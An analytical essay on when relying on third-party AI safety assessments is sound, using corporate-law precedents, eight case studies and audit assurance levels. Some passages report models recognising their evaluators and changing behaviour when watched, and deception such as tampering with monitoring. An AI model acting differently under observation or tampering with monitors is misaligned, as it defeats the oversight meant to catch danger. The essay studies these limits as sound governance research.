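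The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. An employer that publishes no audit is still unlikely to attract attention, because applicants can rarely tell whether the employer should have published one.

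### Who chose what in the eight cases

A decision-maker can influence a verdict by choosing the assessor, the question or the terms of publication. The eight cases differ in how many of these choices it controlled:

| Case | Who chose the assessor | Who chose the question | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: ARC's test and the acceleration forecast | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, mainly through its system card |
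| Cruise's permit | California, by law | The utilities commission, in its 2020 rules | The commission, which voted in public and published its resolution |
| Police facial recognition | The Home Office | The Home Office, though the laboratory defined "equitable" | The Home Office, for the critical report on the national database |
| The 2025 biological risk survey | The Forecasting Research Institute | The institute | The institute |
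| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic made the claims, and METR chose its follow-up questions | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto over the 2026 reviews |
| Claude Fable 5 before launch | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic, though it printed AISI's findings in AISI's own words |
| OpenAI's August investigation | OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
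| Audits under SB 813 | The developer, from bodies that the state designates | Largely the developer and its auditor | No settled practice, because the law has not yet taken effect |

The survey is the only case in which the assessor made all three choices. Its forecasts could still mislead when people quoted the 0.3% figure without its conditions, so using an independent assessor does not prevent misuse of the verdict.

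Cruise did not choose the commission that assessed it, but the commission's vote was weak evidence of safety because its rules dealt mainly with passengers. Anthropic chose METR, which still found the company's evidence inadequate and said so publicly. In these two cases, the question being assessed and the assessor's freedom to criticise mattered more than who chose the assessor. Eight cases picked for their interest can't establish a general rule, and METR may be unusually willing to criticise a company that gives it access.

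The facial recognition case shows how much control over publication can matter. The National Physical Laboratory did not soften its findings on the national database to please the Home Office, but the public had no chance to act on them for more than a year.

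## When relying on an external verdict is sound

Company directors often act on other people's judgements, such as valuations and legal opinions, and American courts have long had to decide when this should protect them from liability. The courts consider both the advice and how the directors used it. Much of their reasoning also applies to a developer that cites an outside test or a police force that cites a study.

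### Directors who rely on experts

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors who rely in good faith on an expert are "fully protected" if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

The Delaware Supreme Court set limits on this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). In September 1980, the directors of Trans Union, which leased railway tank cars, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They saw no documents and heard only a 20-minute talk by the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, about an agreement he had not read. The shares were trading at $38, so the offer looked generous.

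Trans Union's finance chief told the directors that $55 was within a fair range. But he had studied whether a buyer could borrow the purchase price and repay it from the company's cash flow, not what the company was worth. No director asked to see the study or asked why $55 was at the bottom of his range.

The court found the directors grossly negligent. It held that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Some directors testified that a lawyer had told them the law did not require an outside valuation. The court agreed that none was required, but said this was no defence for directors who had not found out what the company was worth. It added that insiders who know a business well are often better placed than outsiders to value it.

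The court also refused to judge the September decision by what the directors learned over the next four months. The same issue of timing applies to METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which drew partly on weeks of public use after the release.

Delaware courts are seldom this strict. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a teaching edition of the ruling, describes it as the only case in which they made disinterested directors pay for breaching the duty of care, and describes the same result as unlikely today. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Disney's shareholders complained that the board's pay expert had never calculated the full cost of dismissing the company's president, Michael Ovitz. The expert later said he wished somebody had. The court held that his regret did not defeat the directors' defence. Shareholders would have to allege specific facts, for example that the directors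 had not really relied on the expert, had chosen him carelessly, or had overlooked something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever he advised.

Directors who stand to gain from a deal get less protection when they rely on an expert. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, objects that the state's Court of Chancery has restricted the reliance defence to disinterested directors, although the statute contains no such limit. He argues that honest directors should not have to guarantee an expert's work, even if they stand to gain from the result. He would protect them only if the unfair part of the deal came from the expert's advice.

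### Telling the adviser everything

American criminal law has a stricter rule about what the adviser must know. The Ninth Circuit's *Advice of Counsel* is a model jury instruction for federal criminal trials in California and other western states. Under it, prosecutors have not proved unlawful intent if the defendant told a lawyer all the material facts before acting, received advice on the specific course of action, and reasonably followed it in good faith. The advice is treated as evidence of what the defendant intended, not as a separate defence.

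The duty to disclose everything transfers well to AI. A developer that hides a serious incident from an assessor cannot fairly cite the favourable result. Honest mistakes can also undermine a verdict. If METR had not questioned Anthropic's first answer about training pressure, it would have based its verdict on a false assumption.

Courts can also count missing evidence against the party that failed to produce it. The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* never produced the original merger agreement or explained its absence, so the court inferred that it would not have supported them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

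Two differences limit the comparison. First, clients usually know what they have done, but developers may not know what their models can do, so an assessor has to look for dangers that the developer has not noticed and so can't disclose. Second, the Delaware rules govern what directors owe to a company and its shareholders, who chose to invest, unlike a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. A developer's board could therefore satisfy a Delaware court and still have exposed strangers to a serious risk.

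### Eight conditions, tested on the cases

The legal rules and the eight cases together suggest eight conditions for sound reliance:

| Condition | A verdict that meets it | A verdict that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It answers the question being decided | METR's May review, for the decision to keep offering Opus 4.6 | California's vote on Cruise, as evidence of safe driving |
| It covers the version and setting deployed | AISI's findings on Fable 5's final safeguards | ARC's test of early versions of GPT-4 |
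| The method could have found the danger | The laboratory test of the national police database, which revealed large differences between groups | The same laboratory's 2023 study, which had only seven false matches at the main threshold |
| The assessor was free to say no and to publish | Any finding under METR's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, which gave up the right to approve METR's reports | The laboratory's findings on the police database, which the public did not see for more than a year |
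| A no would have changed the decision | The study of Essex Police's cameras, which led the force to suspend them | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, for the decision to release the model |
| Those who cite it report its reservations | METR's pilot review, as Anthropic described it | The test of the replacement police algorithm, which the Home Office described as "without bias" |
| It lapses when the facts change | California's permission for Cruise, which stopped automatically when the DMV suspended the company's permits | The experts' 0.3% forecast, if someone quotes it after AI has matched the virologists |
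| Permission comes from a body entitled to give it | California's vote on Cruise | The 2023 police study, because a laboratory cannot authorise the use of cameras |

No verdict in the table meets every condition. The laboratory's test of the police database used a good method, but its findings stayed private. California's vote gave Cruise valid permission but provided little evidence that its cars drove safely.

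A favourable verdict is evidence of low risk only if it is still current, answers the right question, covers the system in use, and comes from a method that could have found the danger and an assessor who was free to reach an unfavourable conclusion. Otherwise, a dangerous system might be almost as likely as a safe one to get a favourable verdict. Another argument can sometimes make up for an unmet condition. For example, GPT-4 changed after ARC tested it, but the test was still useful to anyone with good reason to think that the changes had not given the model the abilities it lacked.

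Gaps in coverage are easy to miss because the finding itself may be accurate. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company's work as if it settled the risk from the whole. They describe four ways this happens:

- The company has riskier models than the one the auditor examined. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed it.
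- The model stays the same but its settings change, for example when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
- Components that are safe alone become dangerous together. Tests of single agents would not have shown what 1,200 of them would do with a shared message board.
- The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights insecurely. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

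A decision-maker's permission is valid if it came from a body that was entitled to grant it and free to refuse, it covers what the decision-maker is doing, and it has not expired or been withdrawn. It can be valid even if the test behind it was poor.

A change in the system can immediately weaken the evidence behind a permission, even if nobody notices, but the permission usually continues until someone acts. The body that grants it should therefore state in advance which changes will end it. Brundage and colleagues want the same for audit findings. They suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

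Publishing a verdict and fully stating its reservations both strengthen it, but the person who commissioned it can learn from it without either. For example, the Home Office had good evidence of bias in the police database before it published any. Outsiders who know only the published claim need the reservations to tell what the verdict covers. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor excluded and why, including any refusal of access.

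Auditors' freedom to criticise depends on their relationships with staff as well as on their contract. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that when auditors work alongside staff and join them for Friday drinks, the staff "become almost your friends", which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Rotating the auditors might keep some of that access while making close friendships less likely.

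A verdict can be good evidence even if the decision-maker would have ignored an unfavourable one, but the decision-maker can't then claim to have relied on it. A verdict counts as permission only if whoever gave it had the power to refuse.

In the opening section's example, waiting costs £4 million, releasing an unsafe model does £100 million of harm, and 10% of models are unsafe. Without a test, the developer should wait. With the strict test, it can release the 86% of models that pass and delay the rest, for an expected cost of about £1.1 million (£0.5 million from unsafe models that pass and £0.6 million from delays). This is £2.9 million less than the cost of always waiting, so the test is worth up to that much to a developer that will act on the result. It is worth nothing to a developer that would release the model whatever the result. The lenient test is also worth nothing, because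 the developer should wait even if the model passes.

### The four assurance levels

A reader often can't check how thorough an assessment was. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would tell the reader what the auditor had access to and how much the conclusion depends on trusting the company:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
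|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | The tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, training logs, safety documents and interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment |
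| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | There were no secret training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | The company complied, even if it was determined to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

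The costs are rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At the first two levels, an auditor may catch mistakes and sloppy practice but is less likely to catch fraud. Apollo's four-month assessment of OpenAI has some features of the second level. But OpenAI chooses the interviewees and can withhold some material, so the assessment's length and a list of the documents reviewed are not enough to establish its level.

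Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. In a limited engagement, such as a review of a company's accounts, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line. The accountant usually concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts were materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, as in a full audit, the accountant tests much more of the underlying evidence and gives an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

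A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is close to the negative form of a verdict, which reports only that no problem was found. Restating it as the positive claim that the safeguards are secure is misleading, because the testers may not have done enough work to support that claim. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that engagements at their lowest assurance level would not count as audits under some standards in other fields.

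AI auditors also have no generally accepted criteria for a safe frontier model that are detailed enough, whereas accounting rules define what a correct set of accounts looks like. Two AI auditors could therefore both offer "reasonable assurance" of safety and mean different things by it.

### How much should a favourable verdict count?

Some people want outside verdicts to count for more because the usual alternative is the developer's own word. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies check their own work has worked poorly in other industries, and that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the checking themselves. They expect good audits to make confident deployment easier, including in high-stakes settings. Demanding near-certainty before accepting a verdict can also cause harm. For example, more people will be injured if it keeps robotaxis that are safer than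 human drivers off the road. It can also stop people from gathering evidence, as Gikay argues about bans on police cameras.

Others accept verdicts as evidence but want the decision-maker to remain responsible. Diakopoulos argues that an audit does not guarantee accountability, and cites research suggesting that audits do not suit some of AI's effects on society, such as harms that appear only over a long period. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The final version of California's SB 813 fits this view, since it makes an audit evidence in court but does not excuse the developer. The difficulty, which Uebler raises about directors, is that an honest decision-maker may be held responsible for an expert's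 mistake.

The most sceptical view is that current methods are too weak to justify taking a catastrophic risk. Its supporters can point to Krywko's report that older models in Transluce's experiment sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to. Newer models no longer do this, so any change in their behaviour is harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being watched. Steinhardt is unconvinced by random sampling because it does not reveal new problems before they happen.

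Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing, but even they say that a very sceptical person would not rely on their third level, which is not yet feasible, when the stakes are very high. A sceptic can still support testing, because an unfavourable result is a good reason to stop, while objecting to treating a favourable result as enough to proceed.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often an unsafe system would pass. In the same example, with a tenth of systems unsafe and 95% of safe ones passing, releasing after a pass is better than waiting only if the pass rate of unsafe systems, *b*, is low enough:

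b < 8.55 × C ÷ (H − C)

Here *C* is the cost of waiting, *H* is the harm from an unsafe system, and 8.55 is the odds of safety before the test (9:1) times 0.95. An assessor could show that a test was strict enough by trying it on systems already known to be unsafe. The last column gives how many such systems the test would have to catch, without missing any, to show this with 95% confidence:

| Harm if the system is unsafe | Highest acceptable pass rate for unsafe systems | Known unsafe systems needed |
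|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 36% | 7 |
| £1 billion | 3.4% | 86 |
| £100 billion | 0.03% | About 8,800 |

People worried about ordinary harms can reasonably trust a test that people worried about catastrophes reject. An assessor could plausibly find seven systems with a common fault and check that the test catches them all. Checking a test for catastrophic risk in the same way would take thousands of models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, which nobody has. An assessor could reach the same confidence in other ways, such as by understanding a model's internal workings well enough to rule out the danger, but it is disputed whether anyone can do this for frontier models.

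The views also differ on what developers would do if people stopped accepting favourable verdicts. If developers would then wait, the public would lose the benefits of the delayed systems but avoid the risk. If they would release their models anyway, rejecting an imperfect test would only remove a check. The answer varies by case. Cruise could not legally have sold driverless rides throughout San Francisco without California's approval, but Anthropic needed nobody's approval to launch Fable 5.

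Whether the decision-maker should stay responsible depends partly on whether the threat of liability makes developers look harder for faults or avoid outside assessors. Anthropic has repeatedly invited METR's criticism without legal protection, so such protection is not always necessary, but a less confident company might avoid assessors without it.
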